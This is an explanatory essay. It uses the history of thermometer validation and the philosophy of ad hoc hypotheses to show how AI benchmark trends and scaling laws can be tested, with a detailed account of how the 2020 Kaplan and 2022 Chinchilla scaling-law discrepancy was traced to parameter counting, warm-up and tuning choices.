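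Physicists could have adopted whichever thermometer made the laws of heat simplest. That is a reasonable way to define a scale, but the simplicity of the laws would then not be evidence for the choice of thermometer. Likewise, someone who picks a test because its scores follow a straight line cannot cite that line as evidence that the test is good.

In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. He assumed that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water would end up halfway between the two, at 40 on his scale of 80 degrees. Mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But the mixture ends up halfway only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. In the following decades René-Just Haüy argued from one theory of heat that such mixtures must be cooler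 than De Luc had calculated, and John Dalton argued from another that they must be warmer. De Luc's test therefore depended on an auxiliary hypothesis that was no better established than the accuracy of the thermometers he was testing.

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimental physicist, made more progress in the 1840s by testing only whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how they were built, a property that Chang calls comparability. He did not try to find out which thermometer gave the true temperature. The test needs almost no theory beyond the assumption that a real quantity has a single value in a given situation, so if two mercury thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

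Regnault found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass agreed at 100 degrees but diverged at higher temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340. Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had not proved the air thermometer correct, only that it behaved more consistently than its rivals.

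A comparability test can rule an instrument out, but an instrument that passes may still be wrong. Chang notes that several types might each have passed and still disagreed with one another. The gap between the air thermometer and one filled with a different gas did grow to almost 3 degrees by 320 degrees. The tests also covered a limited range. Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, had estimated the much higher temperatures of kilns from how far pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but in a passage from NYU's notes Chang judges each of these "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and says that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

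Researchers can apply Regnault's check to AI tests by writing a second set of questions to the same specification, or rewording the instructions, and giving both versions to the same models. The check does not use the scaling curve. If one model's scores on the two versions differ by 8 points, a miss of 8 points from the trend is no reason to doubt the law. If the versions agree, the miss needs some other explanation. The assumption of a single value is less safe for AI tests than it was for heat, because an ability such as reasoning may not be one quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives poverty as an example of a concept with too many sides to fit on one scale without losing some of its meaning.

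Psychologists use a wider set of checks, called construct validation. They work out which other measures a test should agree with if it measures the intended attribute, and then see whether it agrees with them. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that tests of language models need the same treatment. A nomological network is a set of lawful relations that connect an attribute to many others, and a single curve against compute would be only one of those relations.

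*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) applies checks of this kind to a measure that rates an AI system by how long people take to do the tasks it has an even chance of completing. One question on its checklist is whether the time people take predicts which tasks the systems complete. Another is whether one number for a task's difficulty and one for a system's capability can describe the system's chance of success, or whether a model with more numbers fits significantly better. Neither answer depends on the trend over the years being straight, so a good answer supports the measure even if the trend breaks.

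### Correcting the law and the instrument together

On Chang's account, physicists escaped the circle by starting from something they had reason to trust a little, using it to learn more, and then going back to correct the starting point. He calls this epistemic iteration.

People first judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. They accepted early measuring devices, which were unnumbered glass tubes of liquid, because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. But when a person moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while the device gives one reading. People decided to trust the device in such cases, even though they had first accepted it because it agreed with what they felt.

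A numerical example shows why this need not be a vicious circle. When an experimenter mixes two liquids to find the temperature of the mixture, a vessel that starts too warm or too cold changes the result. The vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, which is what the experiment is supposed to find. Chang's solution is to start the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that reading and repeat. If the vessel needs a tenth as much heat per degree as the liquid, an initial error of 11 degrees in the vessel leaves an error of 1 degree in the first reading and less than 0.1 in the second. The experimenter can see that the method is working because successive readings differ by less and less.

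Chang treats this kind of convergence as a sign of success, without claiming that it leads to the truth. According to NYU's notes on the later chapters, he counts any recognised virtue of a theory, such as accuracy, consistency or the prediction of unknown phenomena, as progress, because nobody can check directly how near a theory is to the truth. Flawed instruments can also support one another's results. In the nineteenth century Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and the results converged on about −40°C. None of the three methods had a secure foundation at that temperature, but they worked in different ways and had no obvious reason to share an error.

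Iteration can also fail, and investigators then have to go back and choose a new starting point. Chang's example is alchemy, which produced useful discoveries but failed as a way of making gold.

On this view, researchers may correct a test because of a scaling law, and may also correct the law because of the test. Suppose one model misses the curve, and its developers check the test and find wrong answers in the key. They correct the key, rescore every model and refit the curve. If the next few models need smaller corrections and a separately written test gives similar results, the law and the test have both improved. If every new model needs a correction as large as the last, the corrections are not converging.

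### One missed prediction and several repairs

To compare repairs, suppose four models, trained with 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, score 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test marked out of 100. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so the trend predicts 60 for a fifth model trained with 10^26 operations, but it scores 52.

Suppose also that scores from identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95 per cent prediction interval for the fifth model is then about 54 to 66. It is wider than run-to-run noise alone would make it because the position of the line is also uncertain. A score of 52 falls outside the interval, so it is a trend break, though not a dramatic one.

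The developers might decide that something went wrong with the fifth model and leave it out. They would then keep the old line, which predicts 70 for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

They might instead suppose that training at this scale is less efficient and will stay so. On the old line, a score of 52 corresponds to 10^25.2 operations, so the fifth model behaved as if it had received only about 0.16 (10^−0.8) of its actual compute. If the same multiplier applies to the next model, it will score 62, which is 8 points below the old line.

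A third team might say that the law changed at 10^25 operations. The score rose by 2 points from there to the fifth model, so a line split at that point predicts another 2 points for the next tenfold increase, giving a score of 54.

If the developers set a new efficiency multiplier for each model after seeing its score, they can fit any scores perfectly. A score of 70 at 10^27 needs a multiplier of 1, a score of 54 needs one of 0.025, and a score of 80 needs one of 10. Because the multiplier is calculated from the gap between the predicted and actual scores, it always closes that gap. Pitt and Myung warn in *When a good fit can be bad*, a paper on models of human thinking, that a model can fit well because of properties unrelated to how closely it matches the process behind the data.

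Changing the score axis takes more care to judge. The standard change for a score between 0 and 100 is to plot the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which allows for improvement being harder near the ceiling. Here it makes the prediction slightly worse, because a straight line through the first four log odds predicts a score of 62 for the fifth model, which scored 52. A team could still keep the trend by stretching the axis above 50, so that the step from 50 to 52 takes up as much space as the step from 40 to 50. Any series of rising scores becomes a straight line if the axis is stretched in the right places. The trend on the stretched axis predicts only that the next model will score above 52, unless the team also says how the stretch continues. If it continues at the same rate, the prediction is 54, as with the split line.

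However, researchers can test the stretched axis with existing models. If going from 50 to 52 is as large a gain in ability as going from 40 to 50, other model families should also need about ten times as much compute to get from 50 to 52. If another family does it with only 1.6 times as much, as the original line implies, the stretched axis fails the test.

The predictions of 70, 62 and 54 are quite far apart, but one more model may not decide between them, because the estimates rest on five noisy results. The 95 per cent intervals at 10^27 operations are roughly 62 to 78 if the developers leave out the fifth model, 56 to 68 with a lasting penalty, and 45 to 63 with a split line. A score of 62 would be in the middle of the range for the penalty and at or near the edge of the other two. Repeated runs would help, as would a model with 10^28 operations, for which the three predictions are 80,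 72 and 56.

### Penalties for extra constants

Any repair that adds an adjustable constant improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, so the quality of the fit alone cannot justify the addition. Statisticians deal with this by charging a price for each constant. The two best-known methods are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

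Here k is the number of adjustable constants, n is the number of results, and L is the probability (strictly, the likelihood) that the best-fitting curve gives to the data. Lower values are better. If the noise is normally distributed with a known variance, −2 ln L is the sum of the squared errors divided by that variance, plus a term that can be ignored because it is the same for every curve.

The AIC's penalty of 2 per constant comes from a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. On average, a curve is more accurate on the data used to fit it than on new data, and the gap grows with the number of constants. Akaike showed how to estimate the gap and correct for it. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought the result into philosophy in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). They argued that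 data can support one form of curve over another, through an estimate of how accurately each will predict. Philosophers had usually held that data alone can't settle the form, and that scientists have to choose it by simplicity, prior probabilities or background theory. On Forster and Sober's account, an ad hoc constant is objectionable because it tends to make predictions worse.

Unlike the AIC, the BIC approximates how strongly the data favour one model over another when both were equally probable at the start. Its penalty per constant is larger than the AIC's for eight or more results and smaller for seven or fewer, so it is smaller in the example, which has five.

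| Repair | Constants | AIC | BIC | Prediction at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line refitted to all five models | 2 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 64 |
| Fifth model left out | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 70 |
| Lasting efficiency penalty | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 62 |
| Line split at 10^25 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 54 |
| New multiplier for each model | 5 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Any score |

The refitted line rises by 8.4 points per tenfold increase and misses the five scores by up to 3.2 points. Its squared misses add up to 25.6, or 6.4 after dividing by the variance of 4. The other repairs fit perfectly and are penalized only for their constants. Leaving a model out counts as a third constant because it has the same effect as giving that model its own correction.

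Both criteria favour some repair over refitting a single line, which supports the view that something changed. But they give identical values to three repairs whose predictions differ by up to 16 points. The result also depends on the assumed noise level. If the standard deviation were 4 points instead of 2, the refitted line would have the best AIC, at 5.6, and there would be no good reason to add a repair. If researchers estimated the noise from the same five results, the formulas would fail, because a curve that fits perfectly gives a noise estimate of zero.

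The AIC estimates accuracy on new data similar to the data used to fit the curve, which here means models trained with between 10^22 and 10^26 operations. A small advantage within that range is weak evidence of how well a curve will fit larger models. Both criteria also count only the constants in the final formula, so a researcher who tried ten formulas and published the best one receives the same penalty as a researcher who tried one.

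The split line shows most clearly why a penalty cannot replace further data. The new segment is drawn through only two points, the place where it leaves the old line and the score of 52, so its slope of 2 points has not been tested. The slope also depends on putting the break at exactly 10^25 operations. If the break is at 10^25.2, the old line reaches 52 there, the new slope is zero, and the predicted score at 10^27 is 52. If the score may also drop suddenly at the break, any slope fits the score. A drop of 8 points followed by the old slope, for example, is the same as the lasting efficiency penalty. If researchers fix the break in advance, a model at 10^27 operations is the first that can test the new slope. If they fix the break but choose the size of the drop from the data, that model only sets the slope, and the first test comes at 10^28.

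### Where the support runs out

A trend can still support a measure after researchers have made as many free adjustments as there have been off-trend results. In the example, any repair with one new constant reaches that point at once. The fifth model gives no support to the repaired law, because the new constant would have fitted any score. But the first four models still support the original line, because two of them set its constants and the other two could have missed it. If a sixth model scored 62, there would be fewer adjustments than off-trend results, because the single multiplier of 0.16 would account for both the fifth and sixth results.

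One result that misses the expected value is no reason to give up on a measure. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* (2024) takes its title from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's joking "law" that there will always be discrepancies between experimental results and what scientists expect. Experiments to determine the constants of physics never gave quite the expected value, but physicists still refined those values step by step.

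The rule can also be too lenient, because it doesn't account for a team's choice between repairs. A team that waits for the sixth score can attribute the fifth model's score to a failed run if the sixth is 70, to lower efficiency if it is 62, and to the start of a new regime if it is 54. Each explanation uses one constant, but together they cover almost every score from 45 to 78.

A revision to a measure can be sound even if researchers made it only because the measure broke the trend, so that motive alone does not show that the trend has stopped supporting the measure. When Dalton proposed that the weights of elements in a compound are related in whole-number proportions, his law conflicted with some of the best measurements available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Kuhn's argument that chemists were able to correct and improve their techniques only by assuming the law.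 Kuhn thought this was normal, and that measurements usually test a theory only when there is a rival to compare it with.

Whether researchers apply the revision to every result matters more. Suppose an audit of the invented test finds that the answer key is wrong for 13 per cent of the questions, so that each model lost about 13 per cent of the marks it had earned. Correcting only the fifth model's score raises it from 52 to 60 and restores the trend. Correcting all five scores gives 23, 35, 46, 58 and 60, and the break is as clear as before. The errors could explain the break only if they were concentrated in questions that the fifth model could answer and the smaller ones could not. Auditors who have not seen any model's answers can check that.

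Looking for errors only in disappointing results also biases the outcome, even if every error found is genuine. Most tests contain some mistakes, so a team that searches for them when a score falls below the predicted line, and stops when the score reaches it, will tend to produce a straight trend whether or not the law is true.

The best candidate is that a trend stops being evidence when nobody has named in advance a result that would count as failure, but this needs two qualifications. First, evidence gathered earlier keeps its value. *State of the field*, a review of the debate about novel prediction, notes that philosophers no longer claim that only new predictions support a theory, just that these support it more or better than explanations fitted afterwards. Second, the named failure has to be a result that might plausibly occur. A score below 30 at 10^27 operations would count against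 the invented trend, but no one expects one, so avoiding it adds almost no support for the trend.

Researchers also need to say what result would make them abandon the law and what result would make them abandon the measure, or they can always blame whichever is more convenient. The team that favours the efficiency penalty could announce that a score outside 56 to 68 at 10^27 will refute it, and that they will not introduce a second multiplier. They could also set a condition for the test that does not depend on the curve, such as agreeing to stop using it if a newly written version changes any of the five models' scores by more than 6 points.

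The support declines gradually, so none of these rules marks a sharp boundary. At the start of this section, a valid test gave a straight line half the time and an invalid one gave it one time in twenty. Now suppose that researchers sometimes straighten a crooked trend, and can do so equally easily whether or not the test is valid. The more often they do this, the less a reader who sees only the published line can infer from it.

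| Share of crooked trends that researchers straighten | Chance of a straight line, valid test | Chance of a straight line, invalid test | Probability that the test is valid, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 10 per cent | 0.55 | 0.145 | 0.79 |
| 50 per cent | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.59 |
| 90 per cent | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.51 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Most of the loss of support comes early. A straight line is ten times as probable with a valid test as with an invalid one if researchers never straighten a crooked trend, 3.8 times as probable if they straighten one in ten, and 1.4 times as probable if they straighten half. If they straighten every crooked trend, as in the last row of the table, the line is certain to be straight either way, so seeing it doesn't change the probability that the test is valid.

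If any broken trend can be repaired, learning that a trend needed repair should lower a reader's confidence in the test. Broken trends are more common when a test is invalid, so the probability that the test is valid falls from 0.5 to 0.34. But suppose a repair has to pass an independent check, such as predicting a later model, and that repairs pass half the time when the test is valid and one time in twenty when it is not. A trend that broke and was then repaired successfully would raise the probability to 0.84, nearly as high as a trend that never broke would.

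## 2020 to 2026: why the first scaling laws were wrong and how the corrections were tested

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind concluded that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text, roughly as the first well-known scaling law had recommended. The two findings could not both be right, so at least one assumption behind the earlier law had to be false. Researchers have since blamed the training schedule, the way of counting parameters and the poor training of small models. They could test each explanation by removing the supposed fault and checking whether the results changed as predicted.

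### Two answers to one question

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a larger model can process fewer tokens with the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is the amount of compute, so the number of tokens grows as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. They therefore recommended training very large models on modest amounts of data and stopping well before the loss levelled off. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) note in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

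Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that the best model size for a training compute budget C grows as C^0.50. Parameters and training tokens therefore grow at the same rate, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter at any scale.

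The two exponents imply increasingly different model sizes as the training budget grows. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Extrapolated to roughly Gopher's budget, 5.9 × 10^23 operations, the 2020 formula gives about 820 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tests.

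This novel prediction came true, but the test compared only two ways of dividing one compute budget between model size and training data, and neither was the split that the 2020 formula gives. The result showed that Gopher was too large for its training data, but not that the exponent was exactly 0.50 or why the earlier team had found 0.73.

### The constant E

Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the formula for the loss itself:

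L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The second term is the loss due to limited size and the third is the loss due to limited text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Setting D = C/6N leaves a formula in N alone, in which a larger model shrinks the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where a times the second term equals b times the third, and solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)).

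If a and b are equal, the allocation exponent is 0.50. E does not appear in this calculation, because adding a constant to a curve doesn't move its lowest point, but fitting with a different E gives different values of a and b.

E mainly explains curvature. Under a power law without a floor, such as the 2020 one, loss falls towards zero, which is impossible for human text. With a floor, the line on logarithmic axes flattens as the loss approaches E. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed why the 2020 team could have missed this. They generated artificial results from the 2022 formula at the small sizes used in 2020, counted parameters in the 2020 way and fitted a power law without a floor. It fitted well, with loss falling as C^−0.066 or C^−0.069 depending on the constants used, close to the C^−0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. The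 2022 formula therefore accounts for much of the 2020 formula's apparent success.

Researchers also had good reason to expect a floor before anyone fitted one, so the constant isn't arbitrary in Schindler's sense. Its value is much less secure. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the allocation exponent in three ways. They found the best model at each level of compute along the training curves, trained models of several sizes on the same budget to find the size with the lowest loss, and fitted all five constants of the formula at once. The third method gave a different exponent from the other two.

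Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the plots in Hoffmann's paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its constants enough to bias its predictions. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. The repaired fit agreed with the paper's first two methods, and the team publicly acknowledged the error.

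The table uses the constants as Pearce and Song give them. The last three columns are calculated from the formula at Chinchilla's budget.

| Fit | E | Allocation exponent | Best size | Tokens per parameter | Loss above E for the actual Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.693 | 0.46 | 41 billion | 59 | 0.23 |
| Repaired, 2024 | 1.817 | 0.51 | 73 billion | 18 | 0.16 |

With the original constants, the formula gave a model quite unlike the one the team had built, whereas the corrected constants nearly reproduce the team's model. The two fits also disagree about how much further larger models could reduce the loss.

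This disagreement can be tested, because no model of the same kind should reach a loss below E, which is 1.817 in the repaired fit. The original constants predict that a model trained with about 45 times Chinchilla's compute would reach that loss, while the repaired constants predict about 1.90. Recent training budgets are large enough for such a model, but it would have to use Chinchilla's training text and methods, and the two predictions differ by only 4 per cent, about the usual margin of error.

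Researchers could estimate E more independently, without using the scaling curve. They could generate artificial text by a random process whose unpredictability they can calculate exactly, train a family of models on it and compare the fitted E with the known value. This is harder for ordinary text. Li and colleagues report an earlier finding that better network designs shift only the irreducible loss. If so, E depends partly on the network, and measuring how well people can predict text would give only part of it.

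### The learning-rate schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the 2020 exponent resulted from how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment a network makes during training. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of training, which is called decay. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for very long runs, regardless of the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a model trained with a badly matched decay ends with a higher loss. They did not show that this changes which size of model is best, as their explanation required.

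Porian and colleagues confirmed the premise. The 2020 schedule spread its decay over 131 billion tokens, but the best models at the budgets they studied used at most 10 billion, so the learning rate had hardly begun to fall. After they set each run's decay to finish when its budget did, the allocation exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. In their final experiment they used no decay and still obtained 0.50.

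Pearce and Song reached the same conclusion with much smaller models. They found an exponent of 0.49 with the best constant learning rate for each model size. Giving each model a single learning-rate decay lowered the exponent to 0.46, and training each model separately for each of six budgets, as Hoffmann and colleagues did in 2022, brought it back to 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues had expected separate training to lower the exponent.

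Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay reduced the loss substantially, and more so at larger scales, but had little effect on the best division of compute. The original suggestion was partly right if "schedule" includes the warm-up, although Porian and colleagues think Hoffmann's team mainly meant decay.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, offers another explanation, that the 2020 team extrapolated from early stages of training instead of finished runs. The experiments do not support this as a general explanation, because Porian and colleagues also took losses from part-way through long runs in their experiments without decay, and they still recovered 0.50 once they had fixed the other problems.

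### The last layer, the warm-up and the tuning of small models

Porian and colleagues first reproduced the mistake by copying the 2020 schedule, batch size and way of counting parameters, and then changed one thing at a time. In more than 900 training runs, they trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. OpenWebText2 resembles the text that Kaplan and colleagues used, and RefinedWeb resembles about half of the mixture used to train Chinchilla.

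| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The copied setup gave an exponent well above 0.73, as it should have, because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then lowered it to 0.73 to allow for their very large batches. A batch is the text a model processes between adjustments to its weights.

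The first correction is to count the parameters in the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out. They had excluded the embedding table so that results for models of different depths would fall on one line, and their models probably used the same table for the last layer. The layer contains 94 per cent of the parameters in the smallest of Porian's models but only 8 per cent in the largest. Leaving it out makes the largest model appear about 2,500 times the size of the smallest, when the full count gives about 170 times.

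The mistake makes the line steeper because it exaggerates growth on both axes. Suppose the best size really grows 170-fold while compute grows 170²-fold, or about 30,000-fold, an exponent of 0.50. Leaving out the last layer, which had straightened another curve, multiplies the apparent growth of both by about 14. On logarithmic axes this adds the same length to the rise and the run, which raises the slope to about 0.60.

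The second correction concerns the warm-up. The 2020 schedule took about 1.6 billion tokens to raise the learning rate to its full value, regardless of model size. Many small models reached their best allocation before the warm-up ended or soon after. At small budgets, researchers therefore found that small models needed many extra tokens to get through the warm-up. Once budgets were large enough, the best number of tokens rose slowly and most of the growth went into model size. Porian and colleagues set the warm-up to one token per parameter.

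The last correction was to settings that the 2020 team had largely kept the same for models of all sizes. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, a small model at its best allocation made only a few hundred adjustments. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate for small models, fitted power laws to the results and used them to set the values for large ones. They also found that the optimiser, the program that makes the adjustments, needed a different setting for how strongly it averages over past steps when batches were small.

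Several of their results support the explanation beyond the data used to build it, which makes the change progressive in Lakatos's terms. They tuned the settings only on RefinedWeb, yet the same settings gave 0.52 on OpenWebText2. The final law, extrapolated to about 20,000 times more compute, gave a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's. A 901-million-parameter model, trained with more compute than any run in the fit, matched the predicted loss curve. When they restored the mistakes in counting and warm-up but kept the tuned settings, they obtained 0.72, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reached by adjusting for batch size. A single set of faults therefore accounts for both 2020 figures.

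The team tuned each small model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. Tuning at that ratio could have favoured the answer they found. They argue that it made little difference, partly because small models trained on more tokens per parameter already did well with the old settings. Their analysis of the tuning runs also suggests that perfect tuning would have changed little. The size of each correction is less certain than the total, because it may depend on the order in which the team made the corrections.

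The experiment implies that losses can follow a trend closely even when some of the models were poorly trained. Poor training had raised the small models' loss, and the uncounted layer had made their compute look lower than it was. The two errors nearly cancelled on a plot of loss against compute, so the faulty curve almost matched the fully corrected one. Kaplan and colleagues reported a near-perfect power law, and anyone who judged their training by how well the losses followed it would have found nothing wrong.

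### Recovering the 2020 exponent from the 2022 law

Pearce and Song worked in the opposite direction, starting from the Chinchilla formula and asking what a team would have found if it had used models as small as those of 2020 and left out the embedding parameters. They didn't need to train new models, because they could calculate the loss of any hypothetical model from the formula.

They first related the two ways of counting. From the list of models in the 2022 study, they estimated that

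total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N excludes embeddings. The second term dominates for small models, equals the first at about 10 million parameters, and becomes negligible for very large ones. They then simulated 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent came out at 0.74 with the original 2022 constants and 0.78 with the repaired ones, although the same formula gives 0.46 and 0.51 when they count everything. Strictly, the relationship they derived is not a power law at all, and the fitted exponent describes only that range of sizes.

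They checked this by training five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74 from the same runs. This tests the arithmetic well but is a weaker test of the history, because the simulation starts from the 2022 law and so cannot independently show that the law is correct.

### Where the two accounts differ

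The two teams worked at the same time, and both found that leaving out some parameters raised the exponent, that decay was not needed to obtain an exponent of about 0.50, and that each model size needed its own learning rate. They disagree about how much of the gap the omitted parameters explain. Pearce and Song consider the omission the primary cause. In Porian's experiments it accounts for 0.13 to 0.17 of the total fall of about 0.34 in the exponent, and warm-up and tuning account for most of the rest.

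The two accounts differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, Kaplan's adjusted figure, while Porian and colleagues also explained the measured 0.88. The range of model sizes matters too, because Pearce and Song's simulation included models with fewer than a thousand non-embedding parameters, and such models consist almost entirely of embeddings. Porian and colleagues think Pearce and Song arrived near 0.73 rather than 0.88 because they did not examine the long warm-up. The two accounts are compatible if parameter counting is one of several causes of the gap, but not if it explains nearly all of it.

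Pearce and Song advise researchers to count all parameters, whereas Porian and colleagues count the last layer but not the table at the input, because looking up a token there takes almost no computation. The two rules give different counts only if a model uses separate tables for the input and the last layer.

When Li and colleagues refitted Porian's runs and their own, leaving embeddings out of the compute count had very little effect, but leaving them out of the parameter count substantially changed the law for Porian's runs. On their evidence, the problem is how model size is measured. The definition of compute may have mattered so little because they fitted the loss formula directly, a method that uses compute only when converting the result into an allocation.

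Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimising language models at OpenAI at the time, has called the problem a bug. In a blog post, he admits that he missed it too and asks for a corrective note on the original paper.

### Errors in the second fitting method

Besiroglu and colleagues had corrected the third method so that its results agreed with those of the first two. In 2026 another team criticized the second method, the most widely used. In this method, researchers fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes, plot the loss against the logarithm of size and fit a parabola. They take the size at the parabola's lowest point as the best for that budget, repeat the process for other budgets and draw a line through the results.

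The true curve is only approximately a parabola. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026) tested the method on noise-free artificial data from formulas with known answers. The method was exact when a and b were equal. When they differed, the fitted lowest points were off, and the errors grew if the tested sizes covered too wide a range or were not centred on the best one.

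They then applied the method to data from Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, and obtained the exponent for tokens that Meta had published, 0.537. But compared with a direct fit of the formula, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent at the budget of the largest Llama 3 model. This would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. A simulation of the parabola's known biases produced a loss of only 0.2 per cent, so most of the waste came from the design of the real experiment. After Xu and colleagues removed poorly placed runs, the two methods nearly agreed.

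On Chinchilla's own data the same cleaning reduced the estimated waste from 37.9 to 12.5 per cent, which is still considerable. Both figures were calculated by taking the direct fit as correct, but Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that the standard direct fit is also unreliable, so neither method can serve as a fixed standard for the other. Xu and colleagues propose a more stable procedure for the direct fit, but it does not address the shortage of informative runs.

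None of this has overturned the main result of 2022. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original methods and results under various disturbances and confirmed the 2022 guidance. Two theoretical studies of simplified networks, which Porian and colleagues cite, also derive an exponent of 0.50. But the Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2, possibly because it repeated some of the text, and a study of a simpler type of network found 0.35.

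### How far the fitted exponent depends on the choices behind it

One reason for the disagreements is that the loss changes very little near the best allocation, so small differences in method can move the estimate of that allocation a long way. By the repaired formula, a model with twice Chinchilla's parameters and half its text would have a loss only 0.2 per cent higher, or about 0.004 nats. At low losses, Porian and colleagues put the standard deviation between identical runs at about 0.002 on RefinedWeb and 0.01 on OpenWebText2, so a single pair of runs might not show which model is better. Yet the larger model would waste about 14 per cent of the compute. The 2020 allocation at the same budget would raise the loss by about 3 per cent, and a well-allocated model could match it with about 15 per cent of the compute.

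Li and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data, Porian's models, and their own models, which had between 12 million and 1 billion parameters, under different analysis choices. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum at large budgets was below 18 tokens per parameter, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. A team that samples only around the ratio it expects may therefore find that ratio even if it isn't the true optimum.

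Some fitting choices came close to assuming the answer. Setting a equal to b, which forces the allocation exponent to 0.50, brought the fits for all three datasets close to the Chinchilla law, but when a and b could vary, only the fit for Porian's dataset was close. On the reconstructed data, a fit that started from the published Chinchilla constants ended with nearly the same constants, although a wider search found a fit with a smaller error. When Li and colleagues tried the 2020 formula, it consistently gave an optimal dataset size of one data point. They attribute part of the difficulty to missing details in the 2020 paper.

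McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, made the same point with a single suite of models. They trained 22 networks of different widths and depths, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, on 350 billion tokens each, and saved more than 4,000 intermediate versions. Choosing the best model at each level of compute, they obtained these exponents:

- 0.46 from all the saved versions
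- 0.50 from those saved in the first 100 billion tokens
- 0.80 from those saved after 120 billion tokens

Fitting the formula directly to the full set gave an exponent of 0.70. The spread within this one suite is larger than the gap between 0.50 and 0.73 that started the dispute. Refitting the Chinchilla data using a sample of only five models also raised its exponent, from 0.51 to 0.61.

A published exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the choices behind it, and a match with 0.50 is weak evidence if the researchers could have tried several methods. Stronger evidence for the 2022 law comes from the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built and from experiments in which researchers identified a fault, removed it and found that the exponent changed as expected.

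### Training far past the Chinchilla ratio

Developers now often train small and medium-sized models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This is consistent with the 2022 law, which gives the model size and amount of training data that minimize loss for a fixed training budget, but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. That cost grows with the number of parameters, so a company with many users may prefer a smaller model that took more compute to train.

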